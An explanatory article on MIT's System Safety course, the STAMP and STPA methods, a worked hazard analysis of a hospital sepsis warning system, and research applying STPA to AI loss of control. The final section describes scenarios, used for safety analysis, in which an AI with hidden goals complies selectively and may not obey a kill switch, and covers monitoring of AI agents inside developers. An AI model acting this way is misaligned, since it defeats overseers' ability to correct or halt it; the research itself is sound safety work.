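# MIT's System Safety Course (16.863J) and the Use of STAMP and STPA in AI Safety

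## The course, its materials and its theory of accidents

16.863J, *System Safety*, is a graduate course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on why accidents happen in complex systems and how engineers can find hazards in a design before they cause harm. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics, teaches the course, which is based on her theory of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). According to STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, whether or not any part of the system fails. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies the theory to finding hazards before an accident, and Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) applies it to analysing an accident that has happened.

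MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Safety* (2016) is the newest free edition of the materials. It covers the nature of risk, models of accidents and human error, hazard analysis for software and hardware, design, safety culture and the management of dangerous projects. Most of its cases involve chemical plants, aircraft, spacecraft and oil wells. No session deals with AI, and AI safety researchers took up STPA later.

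### Versions of the course

MIT OpenCourseWare, the university's free archive of teaching materials, has published four versions of the graduate course. The earliest is Leveson's *16.358J / ESD.358J System Safety, Spring 2003*. MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Safety* (2005) carries both the old number, 16.358J, and the current one, 16.863J, which Leveson's *System Safety* (2011) and the 2016 edition kept. The official description has hardly changed, but students in 2011 worked from a draft of Leveson's second book, while those in 2016 had the published text.

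MIT's *Course 16* (2026), the department's list of subjects for fall 2026, still includes the course, as *System Safety Concepts*, taught by Leveson and John Thomas. It meets for three hours on Friday mornings and requires nine hours of other work a week, and students need the instructor's permission to join. The undergraduate version, 16.63J, has the same hours and room.

### STAMP

All safety engineers work from some model of how accidents happen, even if they have never thought about it. In the traditional model, an accident is a chain of events. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week 2 Class Notes* illustrate this with the DC-10 airliner: a cargo door fails, so the floor collapses, so the hydraulics fail, so the aircraft crashes. Breaking any link would prevent the crash, so engineers who use this model make parts stronger, duplicate them, or put barriers between one failure and the next.

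The same notes describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which does not fit this account because no component failed. The spacecraft was lost during its descent to the surface of Mars. Its software controlled the descent engines and had to shut them off at touchdown, which sensors on the landing legs signalled. The sensors also gave false signals when the parachute opened. These should have been harmless because the software was not supposed to be running yet, but the engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The software interpreted the false signals as a landing and shut the engines off in flight.

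Reliability is the probability that a part or system does what its specification requires. Safety is freedom from losses, such as death or injury, that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. The lander was unsafe even though its parts were reliable, so neither more reliable parts nor a backup computer running the same program would have saved it. Conversely, a train whose brakes clamp on whenever it loses a signal is safe but unreliable, because stopping hurts nobody but often keeps the train from arriving.

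The distinction matters more for software. Leveson (2026) points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that software does not wear out or stick as a valve does. Barring a fault in the computer running it, software does exactly what its developers intended, but that behaviour can be unsafe in the surrounding system. Most losses involving software stem from its requirements. Either the developers made wrong or incomplete assumptions about how the controlled system works or what the software had to do, or the system reached a state they had not planned for.

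Leveson reserves the word "failure" for parts that break. In ordinary speech most people would also call the lander's design a failure, but used that broadly, the word covers every accident and no longer helps an engineer decide what to do. In STAMP, component failures are still one cause of accidents, alongside design errors, misunderstandings, bad management and unsafe interactions between parts that all work as designed.

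Safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the way parts interact, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the parts one at a time. Whether a valve is safe, for example, depends on what is in the pipe, who can open it and what they know when they do. STAMP treats safety as a control problem. Engineers start with the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. From these they derive safety constraints, the conditions that the system must keep to. Two examples from the notes are that power must never be on while an access door is open, and that truck drivers must not drive when sleep deprived.

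A controller enforces the constraints. It may be a person, an organisation or a program, and it directs something else through control actions, which are commands or limits. It chooses these actions using a process model, which is its representation of the state of the thing it controls, and it updates the model from feedback. In a person this is a mental model; in software it may be only the values of a few variables. When feedback shows the pressure in a reactor rising, the controller updates its model and acts to lower the pressure. If the sensor is broken, the feedback is late or the training was wrong, the model does not match the reactor, and an action that is sensible according to the model can be disastrous. A controller can also choose badly when its model is correct.

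Real systems have many such loops, one above another. An operator controls a plant, managers control the operator's procedures and training, and a regulator controls the company. The control structure is the diagram that connects these loops through control actions and feedback. Managers and regulators appear in it as controllers, so an analyst can ask the same questions about them as about a thermostat: what they were supposed to keep within limits, what actions they could take, and what information they had. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints. The usual definition multiplies the probability of failures by their severity to get a single number, which her definition does not provide.

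### One accident, explained twice

The course's main worked example is a refinery tank that overflowed. Tank 731 took in sulphuric acid saturated with sulphur dioxide, a gas that burns the eyes, skin and lungs. Described as a chain of events, the accident began at 8:33, when the board operator in the control room opened a valve to send acid to the tank and the flow meter showed no flow. A second operator went out, worked the manual valves and found nothing wrong. At 9:25 the board operator closed the control valve. At 9:37 a high-level alarm sounded, and the operator acknowledged it and soon afterwards disabled it. The tank overflowed at about 9:50, and the gas alarm went off at 10:00. The evacuation alarm sounded at 10:54, after workers nearby had breathed the gas.

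In this account, the operator ignored an alarm and then waited almost an hour. The company came close to the same conclusion in its report, writing that the evidence "should have been sufficient to give the Board Operator a clear indication". *STAMP-Based Analysis of SBS Tank 731 Overflow Accident*, by Leveson, Stringfellow and Thomas, covers the same morning and records the operator's process model at each decision. At 9:37, when the alarm sounded, that model compared with the real tank as follows.

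| | Board operator's belief | Actual state |
|---|---|---|
| Control valve | Closed | Possibly stuck open |
| Flow into the tank | None | Acid had been flowing since some time between 9:11 and 9:25 |
| Level | 7.2 feet | About 8.5 feet |
| Alarm at 7.5 feet | Working, and silent | Not working |
| Alarm at 8.5 feet | False: liquid "tickling" the sensor | Correct |

Each false belief resulted from the plant's design or maintenance. The flow meter was broken. The valve had no position sensor, so the operator could know only that a signal to close had been sent. Nobody had told the operator that the lower alarm was not working, so its silence counted as evidence that the tank was not filling, and only one other alarm contradicted all this evidence.

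The delay in evacuating looks different too. Gas alarms went off about once a month at this unit, nearly always for minor releases. No written procedure set the concentration at which to evacuate, and the gas analyser could not read above 25 parts per million. Company policy left the decision to "any employee", which in practice assigns it to no one. Higher up, the safety department had not marked any of the alarms as critical. One of the tank's two level transmitters had behaved erratically since January 2006, yet nobody wrote a repair order until July 2008. (The analysis calls this a year and a half; the dates make it two and a half.)

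The first explanation leads a company to retrain the operator and replace a flow meter. The second also gives it reason to fit position sensors, write down an evacuation threshold, name the person who must sound the alarm, and find out why safety repairs are delayed for so long.

The evidence for the second explanation is uneven, though. The timings and readings support the account of the operator's beliefs well, but for the upper levels Leveson and colleagues had only the company's report and answers to a few questions. They captioned their diagram of the control structure "almost surely incorrect" and listed the safety department's reasons as unknown. Their analysis of those levels is mostly a list of questions that the investigators should have asked.

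Their analysis also explains hindsight bias, which students meet in the first session. Investigators know the outcome and work backwards from it, so the readings that mattered stand out more to them than they did to someone with several alarms sounding and other work to do. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes for session 3 borrow a distinction from Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, between data that were available and data that people could observe. For instance, the operator "could have trended the data" by calling up a graph of the tank level. But the panel probably showed that graph only on request, and nothing at that point gave the operator a reason to request it. The remedy is to find out why an action made sense to the person at the time.

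### The sessions of 2016

Leveson assigns two of her own books. *Safeware* (1995) covers system safety and computers and supplies much of the material on past accidents, human error and traditional hazard analysis. *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) sets out STAMP, CAST and STPA. The table combines MIT OpenCourseWare's reading list with its list of lecture notes (2016).

| Session | Subject | *Engineering a Safer World* | *Safeware* and other reading | Notes online |
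|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Causality, Bhopal, hindsight bias | Ch. 1–2 | Ch. 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Accident models, STAMP, ethics | Ch. 3–4 | Pp. 129–35, 145–55, 185–93, 197, 202–4; tank accident report | Yes |
| 3 | CAST | Ch. 5, 11 | Pp. 39–48, 53–88 | Yes |
| 4 | Traditional hazard analysis, quantification | – | Pp. 305–11, 313–32, 341–44, 350–58 | Yes |
| 5 | STPA: basic components | Ch. 6; ch. 7, pp. 211–30 | – | Yes |
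| 6 | STPA, how to do it | Ch. 8 | – | No |
| 7 | Design for safety | Pp. 263–73 | Ch. 16; notes by Follensbee | Yes |
| 8 | Human factors | Pp. 273–306 | Pp. 204–24; paper on automation complacency | No |
| 9 | Cyber security | – | Paper by Young and Leveson | No |
| 10 | Operations, regulation | Ch. 12 | Texts assigned in class | Yes |
| 11 | Guest lecture | – | – | No |
| 12 | Management, SUBSAFE | Ch. 13–14 | – | No |
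| 13 | Student projects | – | – | No |

Sessions 1 to 3 cover past accidents, beginning with the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Sessions 4 to 6 cover hazard analysis, starting with the older techniques so that students can see what STPA adds. Sessions 7 to 9 apply the results to design, including protection against deliberate attack and the design of work that people share with automation. The remaining lectures cover the organisations that run dangerous systems, with SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, as the model case.

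### Assignments, CAST and the project

For the first assignment, students watch *Acceptable Risks* (1986), a film about an accident at a chemical company named Citichem. They list the factors that contributed and say whether they think there was a "root cause". The second assignment, "How Safe Is Safe Enough?", appears on MIT OpenCourseWare with a note that its questions have no right answers. The questions are whether a regulator may weigh workers' health against cost, whether executives who knowingly expose workers to cyanide are murderers, and what an employee of a struggling food company should do after hearing of an allergen mistake on the night shift.

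Reading questions come third. Students look for a system that is reliable but not safe, and consider whether it makes sense to speak of the failure of "a pure abstraction like software". One question gives the calculated risk of an accident at Chernobyl as both 10⁻⁹ per year and 10,000 years between failures. These figures are inconsistent, because a rate of 10⁻⁹ per year would mean a billion years between failures, so neither is safe to quote.

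For the fourth assignment students find at least two instances of hindsight bias in the tank report. Each then picks an accident from a list that includes Air France 447, Deepwater Horizon and the Mars Polar Lander, presents the official report to the class, and analyses the accident again with CAST. Leveson warns them off early press coverage, which she considers almost always completely wrong. The instructions that MIT OpenCourseWare publishes amount to this procedure:

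1. State the hazard as a condition of the whole system, never as the behaviour of one component such as an engine or a pilot.
2. Draw the control structure. Give each controller's responsibilities and possible control actions, and label every arrow with the action or information it stands for. Add controllers if later steps turn up causes that have no place in the diagram.
3. Analyse the physical process: what it had to do for safety, which design features were there to do it, what failed or proved inadequate, and what in the surroundings explains that.
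4. Analyse each controller, from software and operators up to companies, regulators and legislatures: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe decisions and control actions, the flaws in its process model, and the pressures, incentives and history that explain what it did.
5. Compare the results with the official report.

CAST differs from an ordinary investigation at step 4. An analyst who has written "operator ignored alarm" under unsafe decisions must still fill in two other headings, and "carelessness" is not a valid entry under either.

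The class project applies STPA to a real system and has eight parts:

1. Describe the system, its goals, any past accidents, and its technical and organisational safety requirements.
2. Define the accidents and hazards that matter to the stakeholders, and choose one or two.
3. Describe the control structure that exists or that somebody needs to create.
4. Find the unsafe control actions of at least one human and one automated controller, and rewrite them as requirements.
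5. Find the causes of those actions, and recommend changes to the technical design and to the human side of it.
6. Decide what the people who operate the system need to know from the analysis, and plan how they will use it.
7. Recommend changes to the safety control structure of the organisation that will use the system.
8. Compare the results with an existing hazard analysis. If there is none, say whether STPA turned up causes that involve no component failure.

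In the instructions, part 4 is "Step 1" and part 5 is "Step 2". In newer texts, STPA has four steps, because defining the losses and hazards counts as a step, and so does drawing the control structure.

### Studying it alone

The biggest gap in the free materials is session 6, "STPA, How to Do It", which has no notes even though it teaches the method most outsiders come to learn. Chapter 8 of *Engineering a Safer World* and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) cover the missing material. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Notes* for the undergraduate course include two more sets of slides on STPA. *An STPA Primer* (2013) is also free, but the handbook is the better guide because the primer is an early version with several sections marked incomplete. *Engineering a Safer World* is a free download from MIT Press, according to the undergraduate syllabus on MIT OpenCourseWare, but readers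 may need a library for *Safeware*. The 2016 list is the better source for chapter numbers. It gives chapter 8 for STPA, while MIT OpenCourseWare's *Readings* for 2011 give chapters 9 and 10.

A sensible start is Leveson's 2026 article, which is short and states the theory in its current form, followed by the slides for session 2 and chapters 1 to 4 of *Engineering a Safer World*. The tank report comes next. Its value as an exercise depends on looking for the hindsight bias before reading the analysis by Leveson and colleagues, which in effect gives the answers. Chapters 5 and 11 of the book then prepare the reader for a CAST analysis. The best accident to analyze is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, because it is on the course's list and a reader without a teacher can check the result against Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*.

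The notes on traditional hazard analysis are worth reading before STPA, since part 8 of the project makes little sense without them. The next steps are chapters 6 to 8, the handbook, and parts 1 to 5 of the project, done on a small system the reader knows firsthand. Design, operations and management can wait until the reader has an analysis to apply them to.

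## How to carry out an STPA, with a hospital warning system as the example

An STPA starts from the outcomes that stakeholders will not accept and works back to the design changes that would prevent them. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide the work into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and find the loss scenarios that explain how harm could occur. The last two steps are called "Step 1" and "Step 2" in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Assignments and Class Project* (2016).

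The example is a warning system for a Dutch hospital, designed to detect late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection that preterm infants catch from their surroundings after the first days of life. Its signs resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often confirm it late, so doctors tend to prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, which can harm the infant. Van den Berg, Medina, Loohuis and colleagues (2023), in *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction*, trained an algorithm to detect the infection earlier from heart rate and oxygen saturation. They used the records of 292 infants with sepsis and 1,497 without, then simulated hourly predictions over each infant's whole stay. With no more than three alarms a day, the algorithm detected at least 47% of cases before doctors suspected sepsis.

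In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to this system, using the published study and conversations with the system's developers. The hospital was running the algorithm in "shadow mode", meaning that clinicians did not use its predictions, so the analysis of clinical use is a forecast. A later version of the paper cites work from 2025 and has a supplement that gives the analysis in more detail. Anything marked "illustration" below is an addition to their analysis.

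### Step 1: losses, boundary and hazards

The analyst asks stakeholders what they value and turns each answer into a loss. Rismani and colleagues list four:

- L1: loss of life or injury to the preterm infants
- L2: loss of time
- L3: loss of reputation or credibility for the physician in charge
- L4: loss of patient privacy

The supplement adds a fifth, loss of quality in both the care and the technology. At this point, analysts choose whose losses count. Parents are on the list of stakeholders, for example, but none of the losses is specific to them. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to write down any loss they deliberately exclude, because every later result traces back to the list of losses. The usual mistake is to list a cause, such as "human error", as a loss.

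The next step is to set the system's boundary, which should include whatever its designers can at least partly control. The designers of a nuclear plant can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it. Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries for the sepsis system: data collection and processing, model development and evaluation, and clinical use. Each has its own hazards. One hazard in data processing is a training set that includes measurements taken only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. An algorithm trained on them could score well in tests and still give no early warning. Van den Berg and colleagues took care to exclude such measurements, but an analyst who considered only clinical use might never have noticed this hazard.

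A hazard names the system, the unsafe condition and the losses it can lead to. One of the hazards in the paper is "Clinician misdiagnoses the patient", which describes one person's behaviour. The course tells students to describe the state of the whole system instead, and the Handbook has the same rule. The supplement's three hazards for clinical use break it too: the physician misunderstands the algorithm's output, wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late. Two hazards that meet the rule would be (illustration):

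- H1: The neonatal unit leaves an infant with late-onset sepsis without effective treatment for more than X hours [L1, L3].
- H2: The neonatal unit gives an infant antibiotics that the infant does not need [L1, L2, L3].

X is a limit that doctors would have to set. With this wording, misdiagnosis becomes one of several causes of H1. An infant with a correct diagnosis is still in danger if the pharmacy is slow or nobody gives the drug, and the original wording covers neither problem. The new wording also separates two errors that "misdiagnoses" combines. They need opposite remedies because a more sensitive alarm makes H1 less likely and H2 more likely.

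The analyst inverts the hazard to get a safety constraint. H1 becomes "the unit must give an infant with late-onset sepsis effective treatment within X hours", which the laboratory, the pharmacy, the staff and the warning system can all help to meet. Inverting the original hazard would give "the clinician must not misdiagnose the patient", which no hospital can enforce. The constraint should not yet name a solution, such as a louder alarm, because that would rule out better ones.

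H1 and H2 do not lead to L4, the loss of privacy, and neither do the supplement's hazards for clinical use. Rismani and colleagues deal with privacy under data processing. An analyst who studied only clinical use would have to add a hazard for privacy loss or record why they left it out.

### Step 2: the control structure

The diagram for clinical use has four boxes: the physician, the medical laboratory, the infant and the warning system. If doctors are free to ignore the warning system, the physician is at the top, with arrows running down for two control actions, "order blood culture test" to the laboratory and "diagnose and prescribe" to the infant. The alarms reach the physician as feedback. If the hospital requires doctors to use the system, Rismani and colleagues place it above the physician, and "alarm of high risk" becomes a third control action.

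The analyst therefore has to decide who controls whom. A controller has authority over what it controls and acts to achieve a goal. Causing a response is not enough. In the Handbook's example, a high-temperature signal may make a controller switch on a fan, but the signal is still feedback. The same software can thus be a controller or a source of feedback, depending on hospital policy. Practice can also differ from policy. If managers demand an explanation every time a doctor overrides an alarm, the alarm has some authority even though the policy calls it advice (illustration). A mistake here rarely ruins the analysis. For example, if an analyst draws a command as feedback, step 4 still covers the case in which it never arrives.

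The analyst works out what feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. An aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect one. The physician has to start treatment when an infant has sepsis, and so must know the infant's condition and how much to trust the warning system when it is silent. For this, the physician needs vital signs, test results and some indication that the warning system is working (illustration). The published description of the control structure includes no such indication, and an analyst can notice this gap before looking for unsafe actions.

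Vague labels such as "command" or "status" are a common fault in these diagrams. Another is to assume that an arrow means someone will obey the instruction or that the report will be true. An arrow shows only that someone can send the instruction or report. Rismani and colleagues left out nurses and parents to keep the diagram simple. A fuller version would need at least the nurses, since they usually give the drugs.

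### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The analyst now takes each control action and asks when it would lead to a hazard. There are four kinds of unsafe control action:

1. The controller does not provide the action.
2. The controller provides it.
3. The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

The last kind applies only to actions that have a duration. Ordering a blood culture is a single act, so that entry would be "not applicable". A course of antibiotics lasts for days, so all four kinds apply to prescribing one.

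| Kind | Unsafe control action | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: Physician does not prescribe antibiotics when the infant has late-onset sepsis [H1] | Paper |
| Provided | UCA-2: Physician prescribes antibiotics when the infant has no infection [H2] | Paper, reworded |
| Too late | UCA-3: Physician prescribes antibiotics more than X hours after sepsis begins [H1] | Paper; the time limit is an illustration |
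| Wrong order | UCA-4: Physician starts antibiotics before staff take blood for the culture, when the infant may have sepsis [H1, H2] | Illustration |
| Stopped too soon | UCA-5: Physician stops antibiotics while the infant still has the infection [H1] | Illustration |
| Continued too long | UCA-6: Physician continues antibiotics after tests have ruled out infection [H2] | Illustration |

UCA-4 leads to a hazard indirectly. Antibiotics can stop bacteria from growing in the culture, so a negative result no longer rules out infection in the infant. Leveson and Thomas recommend adding a comment wherever the link between a UCA and a hazard is not obvious.

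Analysts most often get the context wrong. Whether prescribing antibiotics is unsafe depends on the context, which must state the actual conditions, not what the controller believes. Rismani and colleagues describe one unsafe action as prescribing "based on misinterpretation". Misinterpretation is a cause, which belongs in step 4, so UCA-2 gives the infant's actual condition instead. Another mistake is to replace the context with the outcome, as in "prescribes antibiotics, harming the infant".

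In STPA, analysts also keep an entry when a safeguard exists. Even if they expect a nurse to notice the problem, they assume the worst case, in which the nurse is busy.

Leveson and Thomas state that the four kinds are provably complete. But one kind can contain several cases, such as a dose that is too small or too large, and an analyst can still miss a context.

The analyst then turns each entry into a constraint on the controller. UCA-1 becomes "the physician must prescribe antibiotics when the infant has late-onset sepsis". But the physician cannot observe sepsis directly, and the constraint is of little use until the analyst knows what might prevent the physician from meeting it.

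### Step 4: loss scenarios and requirements

Some scenarios explain why a controller would act unsafely. In others the controller acts correctly and the hazard occurs anyway. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, the slides for a workshop by MIT and Google, sort scenarios into four classes, according to where the control loop goes wrong. Applied to UCA-1, they look like this:

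| Where the loop goes wrong | Scenario | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The alarm sounds, but after many false alarms the physician ignores it | Paper |
| Feedback | The infant has sepsis, no alarm sounds, and the physician assumes the risk is low | Paper |
| Delivery of the action | The physician prescribes antibiotics, but nobody gives them to the infant | Illustration |
| Controlled process | The infant receives the antibiotics, but the bacteria are resistant to them | Illustration |

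In the last two rows, the diagnosis is correct but the infant is untreated or badly treated. These scenarios can lead to H1 but cannot lead to "Clinician misdiagnoses the patient". The scenarios in the supplement's summary of clinical use all concern alarms, beliefs and decision rules, and none concerns a drug that fails to arrive or work. The wording of a hazard in step 1 can therefore limit what an analyst looks for in step 4.

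The feedback scenario shows how to trace an unsafe action to its causes. An infant develops sepsis, but the warning system gives no alert. The physician's process model is now wrong. The physician believes the risk is low and does not prescribe antibiotics. This example comes from Rismani and colleagues, who trace such delays to missing alerts or unclear thresholds.

A competent doctor could believe that silence means the infant is well. But it can also mean that the infant is ill but scores below the alarm threshold, or that a sensor has come loose and the algorithm has no data (illustration). All three cases look the same from the bedside, because the doctor gets no feedback on whether the warning system is working. Similarly, the silence of the alarm on tank 731 seemed to confirm to the operator that the tank was not filling. Even if the doctor knew the system was working, silence would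 not rule out illness, since up to 53% of cases in the simulation had no early alarm.

Requirements follow from the scenario (illustration):

- R1: The warning system must alert the physician when it has had no valid data for more than Y minutes.
- R2: The hospital must tell physicians what share of cases the system misses, and its procedures must not treat silence as a reason to withhold a test.
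- R3: The unit must report every missed case to the developers, who must review the alarm threshold.

R1 supplies the missing feedback, R2 corrects the process model, and R3 adds a second feedback path, from the ward to the people who can change the algorithm. Each requirement traces back through the scenario to UCA-1, H1 and L1, so a manager who wants to drop a requirement can see which loss it was meant to prevent.

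The most common mistake in this step is to list single factors, such as "sensor failure" or "delayed feedback". An engineer given only "sensor failure" might install a better sensor, but the physician would still be misled whenever a sick infant scored below the threshold.

### Keeping the work manageable

The work grows quickly. A control structure with 25 control actions gives 100 questions, because the analyst checks each action for four kinds of unsafe control action. If each action could occur in five relevant contexts, there would be 500 questions. A question can also have more than one answer. In another of their cases, Rismani and colleagues examined four control actions, which makes 16 questions, and found 22 unsafe control actions. They estimate that an analyst can easily find two to five loss scenarios for each unsafe control action, so 100 of them would mean 200 to 500 scenarios.

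Analysts limit this mainly by starting with a coarse diagram. For example, they treat two or three pilots as one "flight crew" and analyse "climb" before the separate commands for pitch and thrust. Rismani and colleagues suggest three or four controllers and controlled processes for a first round, with four or five control actions. The analyst then adds detail where the first round revealed problems. Short lists at the start also help, and the Handbook suggests no more than about seven to ten hazards. Because every result traces to a loss, the team can deal with the worst losses first.

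A coarse diagram can hide failures. If the analyst merges nurses and physicians into one "care team" box, the diagram has no arrow between them, and the analyst may not consider the risk of a prescription getting lost between them.

With these limits, an analysis can take days rather than months. The sepsis study's lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each boundary in another case, not counting the interviews beforehand. Thomas and colleagues report that, in 26 hours of work, Google engineers found seven critical flaws in a software design the company had already approved.

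### The other cases and PHASE

Rismani and colleagues carried out the same analysis on two more systems. One is being developed in Canada to set insulin doses for people with diabetes. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. The other consists of image generators that artists use to make storyboards. The researchers used three boundaries for each of the three systems, which produced nine control diagrams.

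There were three kinds of losses. Safety-critical losses are deaths and injuries. Performance-related losses include lost time, money and reputation. Sociotechnical losses are other harms to people or groups, such as the loss of privacy or of diversity in generated images.

The three cases led to a guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), which students in a graduate course tried out. It keeps STPA's four steps and adds prompts for analysts to consider social harms from the start, draw boundaries around the processes of development and use, allow a component to be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another, and look for hazards that appear when developers retrain a model or people find new uses for it.

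Much of this was already possible with ordinary STPA. The Handbook lets analysts include any loss that stakeholders find unacceptable, and its causes of unsafe control include decision rules that become inadequate as things change. Rismani and colleagues applied the original method to the image generators without adapting it to social risks, and still found social risks they had not seen described before, such as the effect of English-word filters on how language changes. PHASE is therefore most useful as a set of reminders and examples for people who build AI systems and have never done a hazard analysis. Its worked examples need some care because several of their hazards, like those in the sepsis case, describe what one person does.

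## What AI safety and governance researchers have done with the method

Roel Dobbe, one of the three researchers behind the sepsis analysis, argued in a 2022 paper that most work on AI safety, ethics and policy takes too narrow a view of safety. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper uses the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner as an example. Their causes included a culture of concealment inside Boeing, conflicts of interest between the company and the authorities, and the company's influence over its own oversight. Testing the aircraft's software could not have revealed these problems. In 2023, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques, including STPA, that companies building advanced AI could adopt from other safety-critical industries.

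Researchers have used STAMP and STPA to classify the causes of loss of control, to examine an AI developer as an organisation, and to engineer products that contain AI.

### STAMP in AI safety courses

Students of AI safety can learn what STAMP is without learning how to use it. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit organisation, offers a free course, *Introduction to ML Safety*, with one lecture on accident models. The course's *Schedule* lists nine topics for that lecture, with STAMP last and no mention of STPA. According to *Summary of ML Safety Course*, a forum post, the lecture covers STAMP after three models that assume linear causes, including the Swiss cheese model, which represents protection as several imperfect layers.

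The organisation's post *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* says the course covers such material because it is unclear how closely AI safety resembles the safety of cars or planes, so lessons that have held across many industries are a good place to start. *Safety Engineering* (Hendrycks, 2024), a chapter of a later textbook by the course's creator, lists Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* as a source.

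In *Machine Learning in Production*, a course at Carnegie Mellon University, Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025) expect students to use STPA and fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to combinations of failures. They also teach students to treat a machine-learning model as an unreliable component and to design the rest of the product accordingly.

### Classifying the causes of loss of control

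People who write about AI use "loss of control" in several senses. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares two official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report uses the term only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Some researchers worry about a sudden escape from a laboratory, others about a dependence on AI that grows over years. Barrett and colleagues wanted one scheme that could cover all these concerns.

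They chose STAMP mainly because it already treats safety as a control problem. They say people have lost control when a system no longer keeps to its safety constraints. This definition is much broader than either official one and covers ordinary accidents as well as catastrophes.

Barrett and colleagues' other reason for trying STPA was that it can handle systems that include people. People resemble AI models in some ways, since both are hard to see into and both can deceive. A chief executive also controls an organisation whose thousands of members together know far more than any one person. Barrett and colleagues accept that the analogy has limits, because an AI might deceive faster and on a larger scale. An executive can also rely on employees needing their salaries and may hear from employees who report one another, and neither check has an obvious equivalent for an AI model. The analogy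 is a reason to try STPA but weak evidence that it will work on very capable systems, a question Barrett and colleagues leave open.

Barrett and colleagues analyzed a single control loop during normal operation. The controller is human, for example the staff of a company that provides an AI service, and the controlled process contains the AI. The staff can change the model's standing instructions, add safeguards or shut the model down, and they receive feedback about its behavior. For each part of the loop, Barrett and colleagues asked how an advanced AI in the process could make that part inadequate.

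Many of the answers concern the staff. They may know that they should switch a system off but be unwilling to because the business depends on it. They may drop a precaution because nothing has gone wrong for a while, when that was only luck. They may also underestimate the AI and make their safeguards too weak, or overestimate it and rely on it for work it cannot do.

The results form a table that leads from a hazard back to its causes. One of its rows, set out vertically and slightly reworded, is:

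| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The system does not meet safety constraint X |
| Control action | Continued operation, or the kill switch |
| How the action goes wrong | Not provided, or provided for the wrong length of time |
| Type of cause | The controller's process model is wrong |
| Scenario | The AI has different goals from those the controller assumes, and complies only when commands serve its goals or do not interfere with them |
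| Characteristics of the AI | Misaligned objectives, agency, awareness of its situation |

The user fills in "X". Engineers carry out an ordinary STPA of their own system and use the rows as prompts in step 4. Barrett and colleagues also reverse the order of the columns, so that a policymaker can start from a characteristic such as agency and see which hazards it could lead to.

This row combines two events. In one, the operator believes the AI's goals are acceptable and leaves it running. In the other, the operator uses the kill switch and the AI does not comply. The first requires better evidence about the AI's goals, and the second requires a switch that works without the AI's cooperation. The four classes of scenario in the sepsis example distinguish these events, and anyone using the table needs the same distinction.

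Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. Staff check samples of both flagged and unflagged messages. In one scenario, they miscalculate the agent's error rate from these samples and adjust the agent wrongly, so it reports too many threats or too few. Many rows of the table applied to the case. But they wrote both the table and the case, so the trial shows that the table is usable but doesn't show that it helps analysts find causes they would otherwise miss.

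They left out systems with several AI agents, AI that improves itself or alters its own training, and systems with no single controller. They also left out the managers and regulators above the human controller, except to note that they influence which safety constraints the controller works to. Leaving out these higher levels gives up much of what distinguishes STAMP, because an operator's false beliefs can originate there, as they did at the refinery.

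### Examining an AI developer as an organisation

Developers also use AI agents for their own work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an AI agent used inside a company and found causes that unstructured analysis may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) widened the analysis to the company itself, including the levels that Barrett and colleagues left out.

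They define loss of control for this setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to a company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment processes, in time to prevent serious harm. The risk is greatest when an agent can write to the company's codebase and perhaps to the systems that train and test AI models.

Carlucci and colleagues considered several older methods first. Fault trees and similar techniques trace an accident to the failure of a part and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Estimating probabilities was no more suitable, because no catastrophic loss of control has happened from which to calculate a rate, and there is no established way to break such an event into measurable steps.

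No developer publishes a full account of its internal controls, so Carlucci and colleagues constructed a generic company from public documents. They used the safety frameworks and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the system cards that describe the testing and safety of these companies' models. They added the legal duties in California's SB 53, a law on transparency in frontier AI, and the EU's AI Act. The resulting company already restricts access to sensitive resources, monitors its AI agents, runs some of them in restricted environments and normally requires human review before the agents' code enters a shared codebase.

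#### Gaps in the published rules

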